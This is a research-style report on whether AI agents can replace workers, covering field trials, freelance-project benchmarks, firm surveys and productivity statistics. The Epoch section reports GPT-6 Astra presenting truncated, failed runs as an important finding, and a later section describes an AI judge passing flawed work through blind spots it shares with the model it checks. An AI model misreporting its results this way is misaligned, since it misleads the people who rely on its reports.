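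After subtracting the callers' salaries, the lender still did better with people, except on smaller debts, where the two were about equal. A voice system of late 2026 would hold a much better conversation, so these results are weak evidence of how much one would collect. But if borrowers paid less because they felt no obligation to a machine, more fluent speech alone might not raise repayments.

### Sales agents

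In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues published a field experiment in which bots and people offered borrowers a loan renewal. When the bot didn't reveal that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it revealed this at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. Those bots predate modern language models, and companies often can't hide the use of a bot now because California and the European Union have disclosure rules.

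*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, an AI sales agent sold by the company that Tannenbaum founded and runs. From May to September 2026, 20 websites with staffed live chat randomly assigned visitors to either their usual sales staff or Javo, which told visitors that it was an AI. Among visitors who chatted, 11.26% of those who spoke to Javo and 11.20% of those who spoke to staff went on to buy, book or become a sales lead. Satisfaction was almost identical. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

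If the result is right, disclosure now does far less harm than it did in 2019. But visitors could see who was greeting them before they replied, so the people who chatted with Javo may have differed from those who chatted with staff. Tannenbaum also planned to compare all visitors, which would have avoided this problem, but published only the result for those who chatted. The $0.06 is the cost of running and monitoring the software, not the price a website would pay for it.

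In the same trial, Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent and by 16.9% compared with an agent built on GPT-5.2. These figures imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned the websites about 6% less per visitor than no agent, which is hard to believe when only 8% of visitors used it. Tannenbaum does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed, so someone who doesn't sell the product needs to repeat the comparison with human staff.

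### Which tasks suited the AI

| Trial | AI from | What people still did | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection | About 2021 | Took over on the sixth day | A year |
| Alibaba | 2024 | Supervised, and took over 65% of the agent's chats | Seven days after each chat |
| Job interviews | 2025 | Made every hiring decision | A month in the job |
| Javo | 2026 | Took over when a visitor asked | Up to five months, plus 30 days for refunds |

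The AI did best where it followed a set procedure to gather information, as in the job interviews. Applicants want to answer the questions, and a missed answer does limited harm because a test and a recruiter follow the interview. A set procedure was not enough at Alibaba, where the agent handled only standardised problems and a person still had to step in during most chats.

Handing over to a person early helped in both trials that allow a comparison. Alibaba's customers were as satisfied as usual when a worker took over a technical problem after about three exchanges. The lender's staff recovered most, but not all, of the money that the AI had failed to collect. Both companies needed experienced people on hand to take over.

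The results are also better with newer AI, from the AI debt collectors of 2021 to Javo in 2026. Four trials are too few to tell how much of the improvement is due to better models and how much to easier tasks. Repeating Alibaba's trial with a current model would help, since the customers and their problems would be much the same.

None of the trials counted the minutes people spent supervising the AI or reviewing its work, so none measures the full net saving. Alibaba's researchers used repeat contact as a sign of whether the agent had solved the problem, but they did not report how often its answers were correct. No company dismissed a randomly chosen part of its staff and measured how the rest coped.

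Only the debt collection trial followed people for as long as a year. Months after the AI had stopped calling them, borrowers were still paying late. Alibaba's trial was too short to detect such a lasting effect.

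## Tests of AI on whole pieces of professional work

The field experiments mostly tested conversations that lasted a few minutes. Many people are instead paid to produce work, such as a floor plan, an advertisement or a tax return, that a client or employer then judges. Since 2025, several organisations have given AI whole jobs of this kind, with a real brief and its accompanying files, and compared the results with a professional's work or an employer's usual standard.

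These tests are harder to mark than the exams that AI developers often quote, which have short answers that a program can check instantly. A floor plan, for example, has no answer key and can be wrong in dozens of places, so someone has to open the file and measure the walls to find the errors.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 projects already completed by professionals, most of them freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include animated advertisements, product designs, building plans, web games, sound editing and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the means to 28.9 hours and $633.

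The AI gets the same brief and files as the freelancer and has to deliver finished work. Three people then compare the two versions and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

The newest scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which describes the model the company released in November 2026.

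| AI system | Score published by | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3% by about six points either way. The jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is far too large to be chance, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, a gap that chance could explain. Anthropic's comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

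Some news articles, including The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects. 16.1% of 218 is 35, so Fable 5 must have passed three of the last 22 projects, which lowered its score to 15.8%.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from the software and money around the models. In the first round, each project had a budget of $30. For the July 2026 round, the testers allowed $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5, up to 24 hours, and the use of more than 30 professional programs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. They also added a second AI that criticised each draft and sent it back for changes. A firm can buy all of this too, so the higher scores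 are real, but the models alone may have improved less than the scores in the table.

The share of freelance projects that passed more than doubled between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Exam scores would not have predicted this latest jump, since the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many subjects, rose only from 65.6% to 74.2%.

### A bathroom that existed only in the picture

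One client wanted a bathroom redesigned and a flat refurnished, and supplied a scanned floor plan in metres, photographs and some extra measurements. The client asked for three bathroom designs, each with at least three realistic pictures and the 3D model used to make them, and six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches. For the best layout, the client also wanted plans of the lighting, sockets and floor materials, and a drawing showing where to install the toilet.

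In the July round, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the new bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was a crude, misshapen block without any surface materials. Fable 5 drew more accurate floor plans and built a more detailed model, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client still wouldn't accept its work as finished.

Fable 5 came closer on another project, a new version of a client's engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. The picture looked good, but the small claws holding the stone were crudely rounded, a flaw that many customers would miss but a jeweller would notice.

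In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of AI submissions were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% contained corrupted files. Some had more than one of these faults. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one picture to the next.

In 2025 the AI's instructions also barred it from asking questions, which freelancers can do. The researchers had checked that each brief contained enough information, but a designer on a real job would probably ring the client before drawing six layouts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. A test that allowed questions might therefore give newer models higher scores, though someone would have to answer the questions.

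### Longer projects were not harder

When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long the freelancers had taken, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. The models could not do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music from a recording or playtesting a fast video game, but they took only minutes to do others that take a person hours, including digital art and coding.

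*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* also found that AI performance declined only slightly on longer tasks, although length predicts difficulty fairly well in coding. The freelance projects differ in so many other ways that length hardly matters. Freelancers also reported their own hours, often from memory, which would make any pattern harder to detect.

A manager therefore can't protect quality by giving AI the short jobs and people the long ones. AI could do more in 2026 than in the 2023 test with consultants, but it still failed at some tasks that seemed no harder than ones it did well, so a firm has to test it on each kind of work separately.

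### How reliable the human judges are

Mazeika and colleagues reported that their judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judging was reliable, because judges almost always agree when nearly every submission is bad. Two people who each passed 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

The researchers' own checks provide better evidence. They rechecked every submission that the judges had passed, along with 50 randomly chosen comparisons. In those 50, they found no good work that the judges had rejected. A sample of that size can't rule out a few mistakes, but at worst the judges could have wrongly rejected about 6% of submissions. That would put the true automation rate in October 2025 at around 8% instead of 2.5%.

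As the work improves, judges become more likely to make the opposite mistake and accept flawed work. In 2025 they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each comparison. That was long enough to notice that a video lasted only eight seconds, but it may not be long enough to find that a wall is four inches too short, an error the client might not discover until the bath arrives. Mazeika and colleagues expected judging to take longer as AI got better, so the newest scores depend more than the older ones on how carefully the judges looked.

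### Why the automated judge passed bad work

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that inspected both versions of a project and assessed whether a client would accept the AI's. The developers adjusted its strictness until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, the same share as human judges had passed, and then used it on two newer models.

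| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge | Least share of the AI judge's passes that people had refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Out of 240 projects, the AI judge would have passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's, while people passed 15. So about 28 of the judge's passes were wrong, or more if it failed any of the 15 that people passed. A firm that sent clients everything the judge approved would have had most of it rejected.

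The judge had looked accurate on the older models, but it could have matched the overall pass rate while passing the wrong projects. Older models also tended to fail in obvious ways. Newer ones produced work that looked finished, with faults that showed only when somebody opened the 3D file and rotated the object. AI was still bad at operating 3D software, so the judge missed the same things as the AI that had done the work. Catalini and colleagues had predicted this kind of shared blind spot.

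The AI critic that reviewed drafts was still useful, because it could point out faults such as a missing file or an ugly heading for the first AI to fix. But once a critic has approved a draft, the remaining faults are mostly ones it can't detect, and a similar AI making the final decision will probably miss them too.

OpenAI had the same problem on a smaller scale. Its automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI did not consider it a full substitute for expert graders.

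AI can still check some work, as Lijo's experiment with company accounts showed. Current models operate software much better than those of early 2026 did, so a new AI judge would probably catch the faked bathroom. But the work it judged would also be better, and the faults in that work would be harder to find.

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly, so a firm could use an AI judge to decide which of two systems to buy. To decide what to send to clients, the firm would need people to check a sample of the approved work, and to check again whenever it changed models. The sample can be small, since a firm that checked 20 of the GPT-5.5 projects the judge approved would have found about 13 bad ones.

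### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

AI did much better on OpenAI's GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues asked experienced professionals from 44 occupations to write tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief, a care plan or a sales presentation. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with a professional's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

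In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons. By December OpenAI was reporting 70.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 passed 2.5% of the freelance projects, according to Scale Labs' public results table, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

The difference in length probably explains little of the gap. The average GDPval task took an expert about a quarter as long as the average freelance project, but longer freelance projects weren't harder for AI.

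The kind of product matters more. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit language models. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do much of it, and included a lot of video, 3D modelling and design. If they had kept the writing projects, the AI systems' scores would have been higher from the start.

The experts in GDPval also had the easier task of choosing which of two documents they preferred. The AI's draft could win despite a serious mistake if the professional's was worse, or lose even though it was usable. In the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work had to match the freelancer's and be acceptable to a client. Judging by the figures for OpenAI's grader, GDPval's experts agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, so the comparisons are often close or a matter of taste.

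Both tests supply everything the AI needs, but office workers often have to find what they need first. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a test in which the relevant facts are scattered among thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. In mid-2026 the best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

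GDPval is more useful to a firm whose staff write self-contained reports, and the Remote Labor Index is more useful to a design studio. Neither helps a call centre much, because both leave out conversations with customers. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to GDPval's method of choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's effects are so uneven. Their own test covers fields where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable, such as chip design, finance and law.

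### Epoch's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tried to replace its own staff with AI. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a first attempt by the researcher Anson Ho in February 2026. He gave AI agents several tasks from his regular work, and they failed all of them.

The organisation then built a larger set of tasks in five categories. The tasks include designing graphics, planning research and running small experiments (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff grade the results with a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average.

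The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Epoch's designer made a simple chart, while Fable 5.1, which had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style, made one so crowded that readers would have struggled to find its point.

GPT-6 Astra made a more dangerous mistake. It ran an experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusion would have had no reason to doubt it, and Epoch could have published a false result.

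Hong and colleagues stress that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these pieces if an employee had submitted them. A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Epoch has automated some work, however. It removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Staff now leave part of that job to AI. Removing the task was sensible, but it means the test mainly measures work AI hasn't mastered yet, as does the Remote Labor Index, which leaves out content writing. If half of an employee's tasks were making basic charts, AI could take over that half without changing Epoch's published scores.

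### Most projects fail, but fewer each month

In Anthropic's comparison, people rejected Fable 5.2's work on 141 of 240 freelance projects, and every other model failed on nearly four in five or more. Models also did poorly in tests of other fields. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes 50 professional tax assignments, and the best model met at least 95% of the requirements in 10.8% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 4.8%. Surge AI sells data for training AI, so it benefits if models seem to need more of it. According to The College Fix's *Far from human level*, every leading agent, including Fable 5, scored zero on the hardest group of tasks in a mid-2026 Berkeley test, which covered more than 1,500 tasks in 55 occupations.

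Yet the best score on the freelance projects rose from six to 99 in about 13 months. The multiplication in Kremer's O-ring theory can explain such a jump. Suppose a client has 20 requirements and refuses the work if any is missing. An AI that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, satisfies the client on 12% of projects. If it improves to 97%, the share rises to 54%. Someone who looked only at finished projects would have seen almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump.

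For the same reason, a low score on one of the harder tests is weak evidence that AI will still fail it in a year. But the last few requirements may be the hardest to meet, and some of them, such as knowing what a particular client will dislike, may depend on information nobody has written down. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out projects that require teamwork or regular contact with a client, so even a perfect score would not mean AI could replace every freelancer.

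The trend matters more for long-term planning than for immediate staffing decisions. A design studio planning its recruitment for 2028 should take it very seriously, but a studio that dismisses its designers this month has to satisfy its clients with the AI available now.

### What a partly finished job is worth

Suppose a person needs ten hours for a task, and an AI draft meets 65% of the requirements. A colleague spends two hours checking it. If the missing 35% takes 35% of the original time, the repair adds three and a half hours, and the firm saves four and a half. But Hong and colleagues suspect that the models tend to meet the easier requirements. If the missing part takes seven hours, the firm saves only one. If the draft has a fundamental flaw, like the experiment with too little room for answers, someone has to start again, and the firm loses two hours.

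A firm can also simply discard the drafts that fail and pay a person to do those projects from scratch. Trying AI first then pays off if

cost of the attempt + cost of checking < success rate × price of the human work

At Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3%, a firm would break even if an attempt and its checking together cost $83 for the median freelance project, or $261 for one of average price. If an attempt used all of the $150 budget that Fable 5 had in July, the firm would lose money on the median project and save $111, less the cost of checking, on the average one. Fable 5 itself, which succeeded on 15.8% of projects, would have lost the firm money even on the average project at that cost. Many attempts cost less than the limit, and Anthropic has since cut its prices. Still, Kan and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

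The calculation assumes that AI succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, but in October 2025 it succeeded more often on cheap ones. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total price.

Checking would also cost a firm more than it cost the researchers. Their judges could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished version. A firm that has replaced the professional has no such version, so whoever checks the bathroom plan must work out what a good one would look like, which takes much of the skill needed to draw it. Even at a success rate of 41%, the firm needs someone with that skill to check every project, because nobody knows in advance which ones will be good. It could probably employ fewer designers, but it would still need some.

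## Company and national data: whether the productivity gain appears

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, or sometimes by the number of workers. A firm raises its productivity if it replaces staff with AI and sells as much as before, or if it keeps its staff and sells more. If the time savings in the experiments are real and widespread, they should eventually appear in company accounts and national statistics.

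The productivity gains found in experiments may be hard to see in national data, because each experiment covers a small part of the economy. Customer service representatives make up about three million of the 160 million US workers. If AI made all of them 15% more productive, the average gain in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study of technical support, national output per worker would see a one-time rise of about 0.3%. Representatives also earn less than the average worker, so the true figure would be smaller.

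### Pay and hours in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses the most detailed records, which come from Denmark. For the study, the national statistics office invited 115,000 workers to answer questions about AI chatbots. They worked in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect early, including customer support, accounting, law and software development. About 25,000 people from 7,000 workplaces replied in late 2024. The researchers used anonymised personal numbers to match each reply to the tax authorities' monthly record of that person's pay and hours.

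Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than non-users at workplaces without such encouragement, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers therefore compared how much each group's pay had changed since then. If a user's monthly pay rose from 50,000 to 53,000 kroner and a non-user's from 46,000 to 48,760, both rose by 6%, so the researchers would not attribute the pay gap between them to the chatbot.

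By December 2024 the researchers had found no effect on pay or hours and could rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hadn't changed their total work hours by more than 2% either.

Yet the workers said chatbots saved them time. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the average saving at 3%, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, bought their own version and trained people to use it, 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day.

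About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks. Some of the other work existed only because of AI. About 8% of users had taken on new kinds of task where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, compared with roughly 17% where employers promoted them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the AI's output or its compliance with rules, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace.

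Chatbots also created work for some people who had never used one. Among teachers who hadn't, 10% reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI. A school that counted only the hours its chatbot users saved would miss this extra work.

The pay result is limited evidence about productivity. The researchers had no company accounts after 2022, so they couldn't check whether firms were selling more. If workers save 3% of their time and receive a third of the benefit as higher pay, their pay rises by 1%, too little for the study to distinguish from zero. Employers could also keep the whole gain, leaving pay unchanged.

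A comparison of users with non-users also misses any change that affects both. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such changes were small, based partly on the 99.5% of non-users who said AI had not affected their pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) compared whole occupations instead and found that earnings had risen in those more exposed to language models. That method can detect a benefit that users and non-users share, but its results can also reflect anything else that happened to those occupations.

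The Danish study compares workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that didn't, so it doesn't test whether replacing workers raises productivity. To test that, researchers would have to match firms that cut staff for AI with similar firms that kept theirs, then follow their sales, complaints and profits for several years. Good matches would be hard to find, because firms also cut staff when sales fall.

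### What executives report

Executives can see their firms' sales, which the Danish researchers could not. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 69% said their firm used some form of AI, and 41% said it used language models to generate text. But 89% said AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% said it had made no difference to employment.

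The 89% of firms that noticed no effect include some that don't use AI. If all the firms that noticed an effect were AI users, about one user in six noticed one. Many users had also started recently. Among the British firms, the share using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year.

The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. The researchers counted a small rise as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, and calculated an average gain of 0.29% over three years. This method understates very large gains. If one firm in a hundred had raised its productivity by 50% but been counted at 7.5%, the true average would be about 0.7%. An executive may also fail to notice a gain of half a per cent, because sales per employee vary by more than that for other reasons.

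The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the following three years. The Americans expected productivity to rise by about 2.3%. Yotzov and colleagues have some reason to take these forecasts seriously, because the executives had been fairly accurate when predicting their own sales and employment a year ahead. But predicting next year's sales is easier than predicting how much of them will be due to AI, and no one has checked the executives' forecasts of AI's effect.

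The executives expect a gain about five times what they had seen so far. McKinsey's respondents also forecast far more than they had seen when they predicted job cuts in 2025, and their forecast proved too high. But the executives answered before the much stronger models of 2026 came out, so their forecast could be too low.

### Two failure figures

In early 2025, IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives. The executives reported that only 25% of AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years, and 16% had spread across the whole company.

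This result depends on what the executives had expected, so it is not the 75% failure rate that many people take it to be. A project that was expected to save $2 million but saved $1.5 million would fall short, even if it cost only $100,000. The question also covered several years and all kinds of AI, so the answers include older systems that forecast demand or detect fraud. A chief executive with dozens of such projects can probably give only a rough estimate. In the same survey, 85% expected their investments in AI for efficiency to pay off by 2027. IBM sells software and advice to companies whose AI projects have disappointed them.

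The second number, the claim that 95% of AI pilots bring no return, comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which MIT's NANDA project published in July 2025. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, questioned 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. The 95% applies to AI tools that a firm builds or buys for a particular task.

| Stage reached | Specialised AI tools | General chatbots |
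|---|---|---|
| Organisation looked into them | 60% | 80% |
| Organisation ran a pilot | 20% | 50% |
| Organisation put them into use successfully | 5% | 40% |

The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organisations that never piloted a specialised tool. Of those that did, one in four succeeded. General chatbots did far better, but NANDA left them out of the headline figure because it thought they mainly helped individuals and did little for profits.

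NANDA counted a specialised tool as a success only if users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A firm that saved money but never measured the saving could therefore count as a failure. The sample is also small, since 5% of 52 organisations is two or three. NANDA concluded that the main problem with the failed tools was their inability to learn and remember. That may be correct, but NANDA itself develops technology for AI agents that remember and work together.

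Both studies date from the first half of 2025. Neither compares AI projects with ordinary software projects, many of which also disappoint, and neither collected separate data on projects that replaced workers. They are reasonable evidence that many firms bought AI in 2025 without a clear idea of how it would earn money, but they can't show how often replacing a worker pays.

### Software, the best-measured trade

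Software teams keep better records than most. Their systems log when a programmer submits a change, when a colleague approves it and whether it later causes a failure. If rework absorbs the time AI saves, that should be easiest to see in these records.

In July 2025 Faros, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams, published data on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more code changes, but each change took 91% longer to get through review, and there were 9% more bugs per developer. Faros found no clear improvement at the company level.

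If the review time runs from submission to approval, these figures imply that about 3.8 times as many changes would be in review at once. The number in review is the rate at which changes arrive multiplied by how long each one waits for approval, and here 1.98 times as many changes waited 1.91 times as long. The queueing model predicts such a backlog when the number of drafts grows but the number of reviewers doesn't. Reviewers didn't necessarily work 91% longer on each change, because most of the extra time could be waiting.

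The number of code changes is a poor measure of output, since AI makes it easy to produce unneeded changes. Completed tasks are a better measure, and a 21% gain in them would be large in any other trade. But teams can raise the count by dividing their work into smaller tasks, and the teams that use AI heavily may already have been better. In Faros's data up to May 2026, review time and bugs were still growing faster than output, even though the tools had improved.

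DORA, a research programme at Google, uses surveys instead of logs. In 2024 it estimated that when a team's use of AI rose by 25%, the team delivered 1.5% less software and its releases became 7.2% less stable. In DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was associated with more software delivered, but still with less stable releases. More than 80% of respondents thought AI had made them more productive.

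The change between the two surveys suggests that teams had learned to get more finished software out of AI, though DORA relies on respondents' own estimates. Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools and would prefer a good result, whereas Faros benefits if managers worry about hidden bottlenecks. Both still found more output along with more defects or failures. A company would have to estimate what those failures cost to know whether it gained overall, and neither Google nor Faros has published such an estimate.

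### The official figures

US productivity, measured as output per hour outside farming, grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). This is a rise of about 1.2% in three months, which would come to 4.9% if it continued for a year. Productivity was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

In Britain, output per hour rose by 2.5% in the year to the same quarter (Taylor, 2026, *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*). Output rose by 2.0% while hours worked fell by 0.5% (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026, *Q3 2026*).

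These figures are less reliable than they look. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put US productivity growth in the second quarter at 1.4%, and the bureau later raised the figure to 2.1%. Britain's statistics office had been overestimating how many hours people worked. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen found in *UK national productivity trends* (2026) that whether British productivity has recently grown depends on the choice between survey and payroll data.

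| Growth in productivity | Lower estimate | Higher estimate | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4% | 2.1% | Later data |
| US, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% | 4.9% | Later data on output |
| Britain, per hour, yearly average 2009–2019 | 0.7% | 1.3% | Better count of hours |
| Britain, per worker, third quarter of 2024 to second quarter of 2026 | 0.3% | 2.8% | Payroll records instead of a survey |

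The US revision for the third quarter raised the estimated level of output per hour by about 0.3%, as much as the executives thought AI had added in three years. If they were right, nobody could identify AI's contribution from the national total.

The timing also makes it unlikely that AI caused most of the US productivity growth. Haver Analytics' *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, when ChatGPT was weeks old and hardly any firm could have reorganised around it. Growth then slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, although AI was spreading quickly. The executives estimated that AI was adding about 0.1 percentage points a year.

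The figures for late 2026 could include a larger contribution from AI, because AI agents had become much more capable. Reuters suggests that the surge in productivity could explain why the US economy was growing well while adding few jobs. But firms that stop hiring for other reasons, such as high interest rates, may also get more out of their existing staff for a while. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that weak hiring is holding productivity back. Building data centres also adds to output, whether or not the AI they run helps anyone work faster.

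### Four explanations for the missing gain

Experiments often find that AI saves 15% or more of the time on a task, while executives report a productivity gain of 0.29%. Four common explanations for this gap lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What should be visible now | What should happen later |
|---|---|---|
| Rework absorbs the gain | Drafts arrive faster, but hours of review and repair rise | Output rises once errors become rarer or cheaper to find |
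| Firms are still reorganising | Early adopters spend a lot on training and new procedures and gain little | Early adopters overtake later ones that use the same AI |
| Statistics miss changes in quality | Customers get better or worse service while recorded output stays the same | The gap remains until statisticians measure quality |
| The gains are small | Firms gain in proportion to the share of work that AI speeds up | Output rises only as AI does more of the work or does it better |

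Rework clearly offsets some of the productivity gain. The software data fit this explanation best, and a third of the new AI tasks in Denmark consisted of checking. But rework probably doesn't offset the whole gain. The workslop survey implies a loss of about 1% of the wage bill, while Danish workers reported saving 3% of their working time. Workday estimated that people kept about 60% of the time they saved, even with review counted as rework.

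Economists call the second explanation the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the graph. Suppose the kitchen shop spends 500 hours writing procedures for its chatbot and training staff to supervise it. Official statistics count them as hours worked but don't count the better-organised shop as output, so productivity appears to fall. Later the shop benefits without spending those hours again, and productivity appears to rise faster than it really has.

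Something similar may have happened with computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth picked up about a decade later. Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces may be at the bottom of such a curve, since so much of the new work there is setting up and supervising AI. But a technology that never raises productivity would look the same in its first years. This explanation can be tested once some firms have used AI for much longer than others. By the end of 2024, the pay of Danes who adopted chatbots in the first year had risen no more than anyone else's, but that was early, and pay could lag behind output.

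Unmeasured quality can distort the figures in either direction. Alibaba's assistant helped new workers give better-rated service, but the company may not have sold more as a result, so the improvement could be missing from its output. Replacing workers can produce the opposite error. The 1,400 customers who had to contact the kitchen shop again lost time, which no statistic counts as a cost. If the shop dismisses workers and sales don't fall, its recorded productivity rises even though its service is worse. Good national figures would therefore not prove that chatbots had maintained the quality of the work they took over.

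The fourth explanation needs the fewest assumptions. The 11 Danish occupations account for about 20% of hours worked in the country. If everyone in them saved 3% of their time, and nobody else saved any, the whole economy would save 0.6% of its working hours. That is not far from the executives' 0.29%, considering that some of the saved time goes into checking and into work that brings in no extra sales.

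AI saved so little partly because people didn't use it much. Around the end of 2025, US employees told Yotzov and colleagues that they used it for about 1.8 hours a week. Even if it had doubled their speed during those hours, they would have got only about 4.5% more done in a 40-hour week. A large gain on one task can therefore be a small gain for the firm.

Economists who expect small gains disagree with those who expect large ones mainly about how far this use will spread. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points every year. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which also accounts for machinery and buildings, but this difference in measurement explains only a small part of the gap between the estimates.

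Acemoglu's ceiling already looks low if the US executives are right, because they expect more than three times that gain in three years. AI agents that work for hours without supervision could also mean that the gain no longer depends on how long people spend using AI. A programmer may spend ten minutes giving instructions for work that once took two days. If such agents become common outside software and people don't have to redo much of the agents' work, the gain should appear in sales per employee at the firms that use them most well before it is large enough to identify in national statistics.
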